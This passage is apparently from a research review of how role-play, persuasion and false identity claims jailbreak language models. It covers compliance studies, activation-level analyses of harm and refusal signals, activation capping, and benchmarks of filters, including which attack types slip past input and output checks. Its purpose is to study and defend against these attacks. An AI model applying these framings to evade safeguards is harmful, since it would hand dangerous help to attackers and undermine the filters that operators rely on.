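Compliance rose for every combination of model and principle, and 19 of the 21 rises were statistically significant, even though the models' reasoning sometimes identified the tactic, in one case with the words "trying to butter me up". The smaller average rise isn't a reliable measure of progress, because the team changed the models, requests, prompts and grading all at once. The choice of substances also matters, because borderline requests make an effect easier to detect but are a poor guide to requests that models almost always refuse.

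The authority result is the closest to a false-premise attack. In 2025, claiming an expert's backing raised compliance with the lidocaine request from 4.7% to 95.2%. In 2026, the authority prompts raised compliance from 25% to 35%. But both versions of the 2026 prompts used the same imagined scene and differed only in who was asking. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding a famous name to a role-play, and cannot measure the effect of the role-play itself.

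The number of conversations also makes the results look more general than they are. The 2026 rise of 16 points has a margin of error of about half a point if we count only chance in the models' replies. But the team wrote just one pair of prompts for each principle, and the rise varied from 7 to 36 points between pairs. If we treat the seven pairs as a random sample of the persuasive prompts someone might write, the margin is about 10 points either way. Even that is optimistic, because the pairs weren't chosen at random. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, because the results depend so much on how each one is worded.

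Shah and colleagues (2023) had already used personas to jailbreak models, and Zeng and colleagues (2024) had used persuasion techniques. The Wharton experiments are more useful for measuring the effect of persuasion because they paired each persuasive prompt with a control.

### Role-play and false identity on recent models

In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) tested five models in use in mid-2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They wrote 24 scenarios in which someone might misuse biomedical knowledge and worded each one 20 ways. Five of the wordings used role-play, giving 120 role-play prompts per model. On average, the models gave detailed answers to 25.8% of these prompts, with rates for individual models ranging from 5.8% to 50.8%.

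These percentages describe whole products, not just the models' trained refusals. For example, the provider's safeguards blocked 93 of the 480 prompts to GPT-5.6 Sol before the model could answer, and Zhu and colleagues counted those as refusals. They also didn't run the plain requests as a full comparison, so the results show that role-play prompts could still get details out of current products, but not how many of those details the models would have given without the role-play.

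Claims of identity are easier to study on their own. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama that the user had helped to develop them. None of the five accepted the bare claim. The researchers then asked each model to check it by questioning the user. Claude refused because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT asked questions but concluded that knowledge couldn't prove identity. The other three accepted the user as a developer after reading technical answers, although nothing outside the conversation supported the claim.

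A model can accept the claim without acting on it. Qwen and Mistral replied that the user's new status gave no extra access, and Llama kept refusing concrete requests for secrets such as passwords for other software. Llama did claim to see details of its own computer system, but some of these did not match the machine it was running on, so Abbas and Xu treat them as invented, not leaked.

The evidence on access is thinner for Qwen and Mistral than for Llama, because the researchers mostly asked the two models whether their behaviour would change. A stronger test would be to make the same restricted request before and after the model accepts the claim and compare the answers. Still, the experiment gives a good reason to keep identity checks out of the model. If a company lets its chatbot decide who is an administrator and gives administrators more access, accepting a false claim becomes a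 serious error instead of a harmless one.

### Judging a purpose and refusing to help

A model that helps with a harmful request because of a false stated purpose may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and helped anyway. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, offer some evidence on which happens. They used existing jailbreaks to present 100 harmful requests in several ways, and tested 11 models. One copy of each model answered each message, while another copy only scored how likely the message was to be asking for something harmful.

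The copy that answered and the copy that judged often disagreed. With one type of jailbreak, DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to 87 of the 100 requests, yet the judging copy blocked all 100. With another type, GPT-4o's judging copy let 99 requests through, but the answering copy gave no harmful answers. Recognising a harmful purpose and refusing to serve it are therefore partly separate abilities, at least as these prompts measure them. This supports running a separate filter even when the filter is no more capable than the model it protects.

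The study by Xu and colleagues also shows that judgements of purpose can be unreliable. Averaged over the 11 models, the share of messages that the judge let through varied from under 1% to 75%, depending on the type of jailbreak. In some cases the judge just repeated the user's stated purpose and called it legitimate. Messages that looked more like normal requests tended to get through more often, but Xu and colleagues present this as a correlation and didn't test it by changing one feature at a time. They also didn't measure how many harmless messages the same judge would block.

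When an honest locksmith and a burglar send identical messages, no judge can tell them apart, and people disagree about what a model should do in such cases. Xu and colleagues asked 95 people about seven requests that had an innocent stated purpose but could also serve a harmful one. In one, someone worried that their parents had fallen for a scam asked for a list of common scams. Between 9.5% and 56.9% of respondents leaned towards wanting an answer, depending on the request, and every request had some people on each side. Designers of a benchmark that marks each answer to such requests as right or wrong have to decide how to settle that disagreement.

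### From a non-refusal to a usable answer

The easiest way to grade a jailbreak is to check whether the model refused. One classifier in *RefusalBench* scans the first 600 characters of an answer for strong refusal phrases. This takes little compute and is easy to repeat. But models sometimes open with a refusal and then give the information anyway, and such a classifier could count those answers as refusals. The opposite error, counting an answer as a successful jailbreak just because the model didn't refuse, is at least as important for role-play, because a model can stay in character for a page without giving any information the attacker could use.

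Zhu and colleagues instead graded answers on four levels: refusal, general explanation, partial answer with technical details, and complete procedure. The results depend heavily on which level counts as a success. Qwen 3.7 Max gave at least technical details in 64.0% of cases but a complete procedure in only 4.0%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 9.2% and 0.2%. The choice of level also changes how the models rank, since DeepSeek V4 Pro gave at least technical details less often than Qwen (49.2%) but a complete procedure more often (5.8%).

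A confident but wrong procedure could still reach the top level. The automatic grader looked for quantities, materials, ordered steps and similar signs of detail, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't establish whether the information was correct. The 2026 Wharton study has a similar limitation, because the definition of its highest grade required specific quantities, temperatures or yields but didn't require them to be right.

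A frame can also lower the quality of a model's answers. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) call the loss of accuracy the *jailbreak tax*. In a hypothetical test of this effect, a tester sends a model 200 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside a role-play, and has experts examine every answer that isn't a refusal.

| Answers remaining | With the frame | Without the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Not a refusal | 100 | 20 |
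| About the requested subject | 80 | 19 |
| Specific enough to act on in part | 50 | 15 |
| Complete | 30 | 12 |
| Complete and correct | 12 | 9 |

The frame raises the number of complete and correct answers only from 9 to 12, but a tester who counted non-refusals would conclude that it makes the model five times as likely to help. Of the 100 non-refusals with the frame, 20 are off topic, 30 are too vague, 20 leave out necessary steps and 18 contain a serious mistake.

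In the table, 40% of the complete answers were correct with the frame and 75% without it. This doesn't prove that the frame made the model less accurate, because the frame may have led the model to answer harder questions, which it would have answered badly anyway. To measure the jailbreak tax, the tester would have to compare the accuracy of answers to the same questions with and without the frame, and would need to know the right answers. That is difficult for dangerous subjects, where the model refuses most requests made without a frame and publishing an answer key would do harm.

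How strict the grading should be also depends on who is asking. A beginner may need every step, so only the last row matters. An expert could use one correct detail from an otherwise incomplete answer, and might spot the mistakes in a wrong one. Zhu and colleagues assumed an attacker with some scientific training, so they had good reason to use partial technical details as their main threshold. The resulting percentage still measures disclosure, not the share of prompts that made an attack possible.

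### Training on the answer instead of the apparent intent

The same problem of intent affects how developers train refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, which fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks but refused when the same question was worded slightly more suspiciously. The information would have been equally useful or dangerous in both cases, but o3 had learned in training to decide whether to help based on what the user seemed to want.

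OpenAI's alternative, *safe-completion* training, scores the answer on two scales from 0 to 1 and multiplies the results:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

An answer that gives the user everything they asked for but seriously breaks the safety policy gets a reward of 1 × 0 = 0. A safe answer that withholds dangerous details but offers some useful alternatives might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore earns more reward by giving as much help as the policy allows, and a flat refusal is rarely the best choice. Minor violations reduce the reward, but not to zero.

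Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers then compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT users about illicit behaviour, without knowing which version wrote each answer. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers to be safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. The same reviewers also preferred GPT-5, which had the new training, to o3 by similar margins, but this is weaker evidence about the training because the two products differ in many other ways.

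The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have done moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But in the controlled comparison, the new training did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor.

The reported results show a gain in helpfulness overall, but some users do lose out. GPT-5 declined to give the figures in the fireworks question and suggested official standards and manufacturers' data instead. For a licensed pyrotechnician, that is less help than o3 gave. The automatic helpfulness scores tend not to reflect this kind of loss, because they count only answers that the grader considered safe. If the grader marked o3's full answer as unsafe, that answer would be left out of the average, even if it was useful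 to an honest user. The scale also gives a flat refusal 1 point out of 4 and general safety advice 2, so part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from refusing more constructively. The human comparisons are better evidence here because the reviewers saw the answers to every prompt, including the unsafe ones.

Safe-completion training still takes some account of the user's stated purpose. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse even general information it would otherwise give if the user openly states an intention to hurt people. A claim of good intentions, however, shouldn't persuade the model to give details that someone could use to cause harm. A defence against false premises needs this second rule, but Yuan and colleagues tested the training on ordinary ChatGPT traffic and didn't compare the same requests with and without a jailbreak frame. Their results make it plausible that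 the training makes such frames less effective, but don't show by how much.

### Small models, fixed prompts and determined attackers

Many role-play experiments use small open models, which are cheap to run and easy to modify. For example, in *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested how further training on harmless material, such as school maths problems, affects the resistance of models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used five jailbreaks, including role-play and the old DAN prompt, from StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark for testing and grading jailbreaks.

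After Vennemeyer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the maths problems, the average success rate of the five jailbreaks ranged from 6.8% to 11.5%, depending on which of six training methods they used. With the DAN prompt, the methods gave similar results after a little training and differed more after further training. A jailbreak result for an open model may therefore not hold for a product that a company has built by training that model further. It is an even weaker guide to a large commercial model with different safety training.

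Experimenters write the prompts in advance and keep them fixed, which makes a fair comparison possible. This limits the results for any model, because fixed prompts leave out adaptive attackers, who care about the best of many attempts rather than the average.

In *BioDisclose*, Claude Sonnet 5 gave detailed answers to 44 of the 480 prompts (9.2%). The prompts covered 24 scenarios, each worded in 20 ways. The average doesn't show how many of those scenarios produced detailed answers. All 44 answers could have come from three scenarios, with none from the other 21. Or they could have been spread over all 24, in which case someone willing to try every wording would have got details in every scenario.

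## Measurements inside the model when a role-play frame succeeds

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a model often answered requests that another copy of it had labelled harmful. The two copies had different tasks, so comparing them can't show what happens inside a single run when a role-play gets a harmful answer. The frame might prevent the model from forming an internal signal of harm, or it might leave that signal intact and change only what the model does next. Researchers can study this directly in open models, whose internal computations anyone can record and edit. This matters for defence because further training or a filter can use the signal only if it survives the frame.

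### Activations, directions and interventions

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, it holds a list of numbers, called activations, that each layer updates. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so each list can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

Some directions in the model's activation space correspond to properties of the text. To look for a harmfulness direction, researchers run a model on many harmful and many harmless prompts, average the activations for each set, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. A new prompt's projection is how far its activations lie along that direction. Cosine similarity compares two directions, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

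When researchers say that a model "recognises" harm, they usually mean that its activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in this way. But if the harmful prompts mention weapons more often, the arrow may track the topic instead of the harm, and even an arrow that does track harm may have no effect on the answer. Researchers therefore also use causal interventions, in which they edit the activations while the model runs, keep the prompt fixed, and check whether the answer changes.

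### Separate signals for harm and refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the paper found one direction on which refusal depended. Adding this direction to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse those too. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B responded to a question about the health benefits of yoga by saying that the information could be dangerous.

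That result left it unclear whether the direction represents harm or only the act of refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, after the fixed tokens that close the user's turn. The activations at the first position grouped by whether the request was harmful, and those at the second by whether the model refused. The directions from the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

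Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to tell them apart. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request about making a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

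The second half of that test is weaker than the first, because "No" is a word of refusal. When the researchers added the refusal direction to a question about making a bomb, the model also answered "No", as if the request were harmless. They accept in the discussion under their online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, that this direction may work shallowly, by triggering words of refusal. The test gives better evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model assesses a request.

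Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, but this pattern does not hold for all jailbreaks. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 8B. The old DAN persona suppressed refusal and left the harmfulness signal in place. Attacks that reworded the request lowered the harmfulness signal instead, and attacks that disguised it as computer code lowered both signals.

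Chua and colleagues also measured activations while the model wrote its answer. The harmfulness signal returned strongly for the persona and rewording attacks and more weakly for the disguised ones, but by then the model had already started to comply. Based on this finding, they trained a defence that makes the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together, in both the prompt and the answer. This cut the average success rate across four attacks to a little over a fifth of its original level on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

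### Measuring the link from harm to refusal

The most detailed study of role-play frames is by Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They took harmful requests from the standard benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench and wrote a counterpart for each with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output but no harmful goal. They then presented both versions plainly and inside four role-play frames. Their four main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 14B.

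The harmless counterparts let the researchers subtract most of what the topic and the frame contribute to the activations. At a given point in the prompt, they averaged the activations for the harmful requests, averaged those for the harmless counterparts, and took the difference. They call this difference the harmful–benign contrast. If **r** is the contrast without the frame and **δ** is the contrast with it, the projection score is

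score = (**δ** · **r**) / (**r** · **r**),

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. (The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) A score near 1 means that the frame has left the original contrast at about full strength. A score near 0 means that little of it remains in its original direction.

They calculated the score over the tokens of the request to get *harmfulness retention*. To get *refusal transfer*, they calculated it over the fixed tokens that introduce the model's answer, before the model writes anything.

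Here is an invented example with two numbers per token instead of thousands:

| Place and presentation | Harmful average | Harmless average | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, plain | (5, 6) | (2, 2) | (3, 4) |
| Request, role-play | (7, 5) | (4, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Start of answer, plain | (8, 3) | (2, 1) | (6, 2) |
| Start of answer, role-play | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | (1, −1) |

Harmfulness retention is (3×3 + 3×4) / (3×3 + 4×4) = 21/25 = 0.84. Refusal transfer is (1×6 − 1×2) / (6×6 + 2×2) = 4/40 = 0.10. In this example, the frame leaves 84% of the harmfulness contrast at the request but only 10% of the refusal contrast at the start of the answer.

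The score can fall because the contrast gets shorter, changes direction, or does both. At the start of the answer in the example, the role-play contrast has 22% of its original length and a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the original. Multiplying these gives 0.10.

### What the role-play frames changed

The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of plainly worded harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark, but only 0% to 10.4% when the requests were framed as role-play, averaged over the four frames. Part of this drop may be due to a difference in system messages. For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts included a short system message with an instruction to be a helpful assistant, and the role-play prompts didn't. In a separate evaluation of three models that kept the system message constant, refusals still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%, and harmful answers rose from 13.9%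 to 80.2%.

For the internal measurements, Chowdhury and colleagues kept only requests that the model had refused when they were made without role-play. They split these into requests the model stopped refusing under role-play and requests it still refused. The table gives the ranges across Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, with measurements averaged over the last quarter of the layers.

| | AdvBench | HarmBench |
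|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness retention, refusal removed | 0.75–0.80 | 0.79–0.85 |
| Harmfulness retention, refusal kept | 0.74–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Refusal transfer, refusal removed | 0.09–0.14 | 0.17–0.25 |
| Refusal transfer, refusal kept | 0.26–0.30 | 0.35–0.40 |

The contrast at the request was about equally strong whether or not the role-play succeeded. At the start of the answer it was much weaker, and weakest where the model had stopped refusing. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern *safety-relay attenuation*, where the "relay" is a proposed link that carries information about harm from the request to the decision to refuse.

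For several combinations of model and frame, the group of requests that the model still refused had fewer than ten members. The researchers repeated the comparison with a shared reference contrast and with the smallest groups left out, and the gap in refusal transfer remained. Qwen 3 never refused inside the role-plays, so it had no such group.

The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, which was tested with one frame. The frame raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%, and where it turned a refusal into a harmful answer, harmfulness retention was 0.74 and refusal transfer was 0.07. Letting Qwen 3 reason before answering helped little. On a matched set of AdvBench requests, it gave harmful answers inside the role-plays 97.4% of the time without reasoning and 91.1% of the time with it.

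The design of these models makes the high score at the request less surprising. They process text from left to right, so any part of a frame that comes after the request can't change the activations at the request. It can change only later activations, including those at the start of the answer. As Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge, this design therefore produces some of the difference between the scores at the request and at the start of the answer, and the scores don't show that information was lost between them.

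The contrast might also weaken because a frame makes the harmless request seem more harmful, rather than making the harmful one seem less so. In one test on Llama, the judge labelled 31.4% of the answers to harmless requests as harmful when those requests sat inside part of a role-play. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had drifted into harmful material or the judge had made mistakes. If the model had drifted, the contrast would shrink because both requests were leading to similar answers.

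### Restoring refusal

To test whether the internal change matters, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing part of the contrast back at the start of the answer and left the role-play prompt unchanged. In the invented example, they would add (6, 2) − (1, −1) = (5, 3) to the activations for harmful requests.

With the best settings, Llama 3.1 again refused every request for every frame on both benchmarks. Gemma 2's best refusal rates ranged from 76% to 100%, and Qwen 2.5's from 71% to 100%. Qwen 3 was much less consistent. On AdvBench, the edit raised its refusal rate by 99 and 100 percentage points for two frames, but by only 0.2 points for a third.

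These figures show that the activations at the start of the answer can control refusal, but they overstate how well a repair would work in practice, because the researchers calculated the edit from the same requests they tested it on and reported the best result from many layers and strengths. They then ran a stricter test, fixing the settings in advance and reversing the internal effect of one part of a frame. Averaged over two frames, the largest reductions in harmful answers ranged from 35 percentage points in Qwen 3 to 72 in Gemma 2. However, most of the requests in this test had already appeared in earlier stages of the project.

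The edits in this stricter test also caused unwanted refusals. One of them raised refusals of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. A model edited to refuse nearly everything will refuse harmful requests too, but this doesn't show that it has regained the ability to act on the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Training the harmfulness and refusal signals to rise together, as Chua and colleagues did, is a more promising defence because it also penalises both signals on harmless prompts.

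### Distance from the default character

The study of the relay examines how a model treats harmful and harmless requests differently. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) study which character the model is playing. They build on the role-play account of Shanahan and colleagues, and try to measure how far a model has moved from the helpful assistant it was trained to be by default.

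The researchers used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including consultants, jesters and ghosts, and wrote five instructions for eliciting each one. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged how fully each answer expressed the role. The researchers discarded answers that didn't express it and averaged the activations over the rest, which gave each role a position in the activation space.

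The main dimension along which the roles differed was similar in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other, close to the default assistant. To measure closeness to the assistant directly, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average position of the fully played roles from the average position of the default assistant. They call the resulting vector the Assistant Axis, and a high projection on it means the model is close to its usual character.

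The axis seems to draw on characters that a model learns before it is trained as a chatbot. When the researchers pushed base models towards the assistant end, the models became more likely to describe themselves in supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants. This fits the idea that later training selects and adapts a character from the training text.

Lu and colleagues then sampled 1,100 combinations of persona and harmful question from Shah and colleagues' 2023 jailbreak dataset. With the personas, the models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end significantly reduced the harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the models still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

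Another experiment on drift separated the change of character from the harmful request. In the first turn, the model took on a role and answered an unrelated question. In the second, it received a harmful question. Models that were further from the assistant end of the axis in the first turn tended to give more harmful answers in the second, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance along the axis accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The nature of the role also matters, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

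*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some further support from a model that its researchers trained to have an evil character. It reports that successful persona jailbreaks strongly activated the direction for that character, while failed direct requests left it near its baseline. But these two groups differ both in whether the prompt contained a persona and in whether it succeeded, so a comparison of successful and failed prompts with the same persona would be more informative.

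If the role-play account is right, a shift in character should also build up over a conversation, but the results are mixed. In simulated conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, the models moved steadily away from the assistant end, while in conversations about coding they mostly stayed near it. Their position depended mainly on the user's latest message. In one example, Qwen 3 32B moved away from the assistant end as it took on a criminal persona, then returned as the user asked for practical explanations. By the end, it refused a harmful question in half of the repeated runs, after consistently answering the earlier ones.

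### Activation capping

If distance from the default character makes harmful answers more likely, a developer could limit that distance. Lu and colleagues call their method *activation capping*. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activations *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0).

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection of the activations on it, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the method adds three units of *v* to bring the projection up to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Unlike constant steering, the method doesn't alter the activations as long as the model stays near its usual character.

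The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of projections in their collection of default and role-play answers, which was close to the average for the default assistant. They applied the cap to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama. They didn't report a capping result for Gemma.

The cap reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings improved the scores slightly.

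Even at the lowest uncapped success rate in the study, 65.3%, a 60% reduction would leave about 26% of attacks succeeding. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using these jailbreaks and capability tests, so the cap could perform worse on new attacks. They didn't test an adaptive attacker. None of the four capability tests measures how well a model writes fiction or plays a harmless character, the abilities a cap seems most likely to damage. In the criminal-persona example, capped Qwen still took on the role but refused or suggested legal alternatives, so at least in that conversation the cap didn't prevent role-play entirely.

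### Do the two accounts conflict?

A role-play may succeed by weakening the link between detecting harm and refusing, or by moving the model away from a character that avoids harm. Both explanations could be true, and the change of character could be what weakens the link.

Each measurement misses much of what the other captures, so they aren't direct alternatives. Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the activations for harmless requests inside the same frame, which removes any movement away from the default character that harmful and harmless requests share equally. In the invented example, the role-play shifts both averages at the request by two units along the first number, and the shift cancels out in the contrast. The Assistant Axis picks up such a general shift, but a projection on it doesn't show whether the model still treats harmful and harmless requests differently.

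Adding back the missing contrast made the models refuse harmful requests again, while moving the model towards its default character mostly produced harmless answers, with few extra refusals. The Assistant Axis may therefore affect what kind of help the model offers more than whether it refuses.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the refusal direction was almost at right angles to the Assistant Axis, with cosine similarities of −0.12 and −0.06. A separate direction for a compliant persona was also nearly at right angles to the axis, yet strengthening it suppressed refusals. A character can apparently affect refusal without simply cancelling the refusal signal, and its compliance may be what matters, rather than its distance from the default assistant.

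Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal and that the persona stops the later layers from expressing it. Their main evidence is that removing the persona direction in Llama restored refusals to 96.8%, close to the normal 97.4%, while removing a random direction did not. But they had artificially added the persona direction at a late layer and then removed it at that same layer, which largely undoes their own edit. Removing it at an earlier layer could hardly have worked, because it hadn't been added yet. The experiment shows that a persona direction can suppress refusal, but it is weaker evidence about where a role-play prompt has its effect.

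A better test would measure both quantities in the same model on the same role-plays, including attempts that fail. If drift from the default character explains why attacks succeed, its size should predict which attempts succeed, and limiting it should restore the contrast at the start of the answer. If the link can weaken independently of drift, refusal transfer should predict success even among attempts with equal drift, and restoring the link should produce a model that stays in character but declines the harmful part. Nobody has yet reported this experiment.

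### Larger models and false claims

Most of these experiments used models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, which were well behind the best commercial systems. Lu and colleagues note that none of their three models was a frontier model and that they ran all three without reasoning. Some evidence suggests that the signals aren't specific to one design. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, transferred a harm detector from a transformer, the usual kind of language model, to a state-space model, which combines information from different parts of a text differently. On a difficult category of prompts absent from its training, the transferred detector scored 0.75, compared with 0.78 for the state-space model's own detector, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But these models were also small, and role-play may affect the signals differently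 in each design even if the signals are similar.

The relay scores are also averages over groups of requests. An average contrast can stay strong while the signal disappears for a minority of requests, and an attacker needs only one that works. To find the detection rate of a linear probe that reads the model's activations, researchers therefore have to run the probe on individual exchanges rather than infer the rate from a high harmfulness retention score.

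Researchers have studied false claims much less than invented characters. The nearest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who built a detector from the harmfulness signal and tested it on persuasion prompts. In Qwen 2, it classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate filter model from Meta. A harm signal can therefore persist in a persuasive context, but persuasion includes much more than lying about a job or a purpose, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a false claim.

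An experiment on false claims could also help to separate the two accounts. A user's false claim to be a nurse gives the model no new character to play. If such a claim reduced refusal transfer while the model stayed at the assistant end of the axis, the weakened link would be the more general explanation, and drift would be one of several possible causes.

A model's activations can't show whether a user who claims to be a nurse is telling the truth, because a real nurse and an impostor who send the same messages produce the same activations up to the start of the answer.

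## Benchmark tests of input and output filters

Role-play and false premises should do little to get an attack past a filter, because the request and the answer are usually still in plain words. Benchmarks test this by running the same attacks through a model and its filters and counting what each filter flags. Better benchmarks also count the harmless requests that each filter blocks.

### Ten attacks against six filters

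Xin and colleagues published the main benchmark in December 2025. They combined five older test sets, removed near-duplicates, kept 417 harmful requests in ten categories, and paired each request with a harmless one. They ran ten published attacks on seven models from 2023 and 2024, though not every attack on every model. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, and five small open models, including Vicuna-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4 judged whether each answer served the harmful goal.

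The nested-fiction and multi-turn attacks matter most here. The nested-fiction attack is role-based and puts the request inside several layers of story. The multi-turn attack starts with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one over several messages.

The six filters work in different ways. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service are classifiers that recognise harmful content in prompts and answers. PromptGuard and InjecGuard are small classifiers that look for signs of an attack, such as attempts to override instructions. OpenAI's o3 is a general-purpose reasoning model, which the researchers asked whether a text described harmful behaviour.

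GradSafe checks only prompts. It pairs each prompt with a compliant reply such as "Sure" and computes how training on that pair would change the parts of a Llama 2 model that matter most for safety. Harmful prompts tend to produce a recognisable pattern of changes.

The table gives the share of prompts that each filter flagged at the input stage. The two attack columns are for GPT-4o.

| Filter | Harmless requests | Plain harmful requests | Nested fiction | Multi-turn attack |
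|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 5% | 77% | 73% | 76% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 47% | 54% | 46% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 97% | 15% | 97% |
| o3 | 14% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

PromptGuard flagged every harmless request, so its perfect score on the attacks doesn't show that it can tell attacks from harmless requests. Nested fiction made little difference to the three filters that look for harmful content. The largest drop was Llama Guard's, from 96% to 88%. This fits the idea that filters can still detect the harmful request inside the story.

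GradSafe's detection rate fell from 97% to 15%. GradSafe depends on how a language model reacts to the prompt, so a frame that changes that reaction can apparently change the filter's classification too. This is a reason for caution about filters that use a model's internals, although a linear probe reads activations, whereas GradSafe uses gradients.

A frame may help an attacker more when the attack also rewrites the request. In another of the ten attacks, a second language model keeps revising the prompt until the target complies, and the paper's examples mostly use invented jobs and fictional projects. On GPT-4o, Llama Guard flagged 38% of these prompts and 25% of the answers, and 48% of the attempts passed both checks. With o3 as the filter, 4% passed. Filter quality therefore matters a great deal, as Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 when they called for safeguards as sophisticated as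 the model.

Some of the examples that passed both of OpenAI's checks were mild, such as a conspiracy article about 5G and a cocktail recipe that never identifies its supposedly banned ingredient.

### Nested fiction, with one row worked through

The next table follows Llama Guard through both attacks. Each figure is a share of all attempts.

| Attack and model | Harmful answers | Input detection | Output detection | Pass rate |
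|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fiction, Vicuna-7B | 62% | 87% | 53% | 9% |
| Nested fiction, GPT-4o | 5% | 88% | 4% | 13% |
| Multi-turn, GPT-4 Turbo | 32% | 96% | 14% | 4% |
| Multi-turn, GPT-4o | 43% | 95% | 11% | 4% |

In the Vicuna-7B row, the input check missed 13 attempts in 100 and the output check missed 47. If the misses were independent, about 6 attempts in 100 (0.13 × 0.47) would pass both checks, but 9 did. The output check missed 69% of the attempts that got past the input check (9 of 13), compared with 47% of all attempts. With 417 attempts, a gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. The two checks tend to miss the same attempts, so adding the output check gives less protection than its own detection rate suggests.

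One possible reason is that the same classifier checks both the input and the output, so it misses the same kinds of content each time. A less worrying possibility is that both checks were right to let some requests and answers through, since a mild request tends to get a mild answer. The published rates don't distinguish between the two explanations.

At most 9 in 100 attack attempts produced a harmful answer that escaped both checks, compared with 62 for the model without filters. The output check alone would have missed at least 9 harmful answers, because the model gave 62 and the check flagged only 53 answers in total. It would have missed more if some of those 53 were harmless.

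Other figures in the Vicuna row look wrong. The PromptGuard and InjecGuard figures seem to be swapped, judging by the results for other models. The paper also gives an average pass rate of 49% for the row, but the six filters' pass rates average less than 23%. The Llama Guard figures are consistent with one another and with Llama Guard's results for the same attack on other models.

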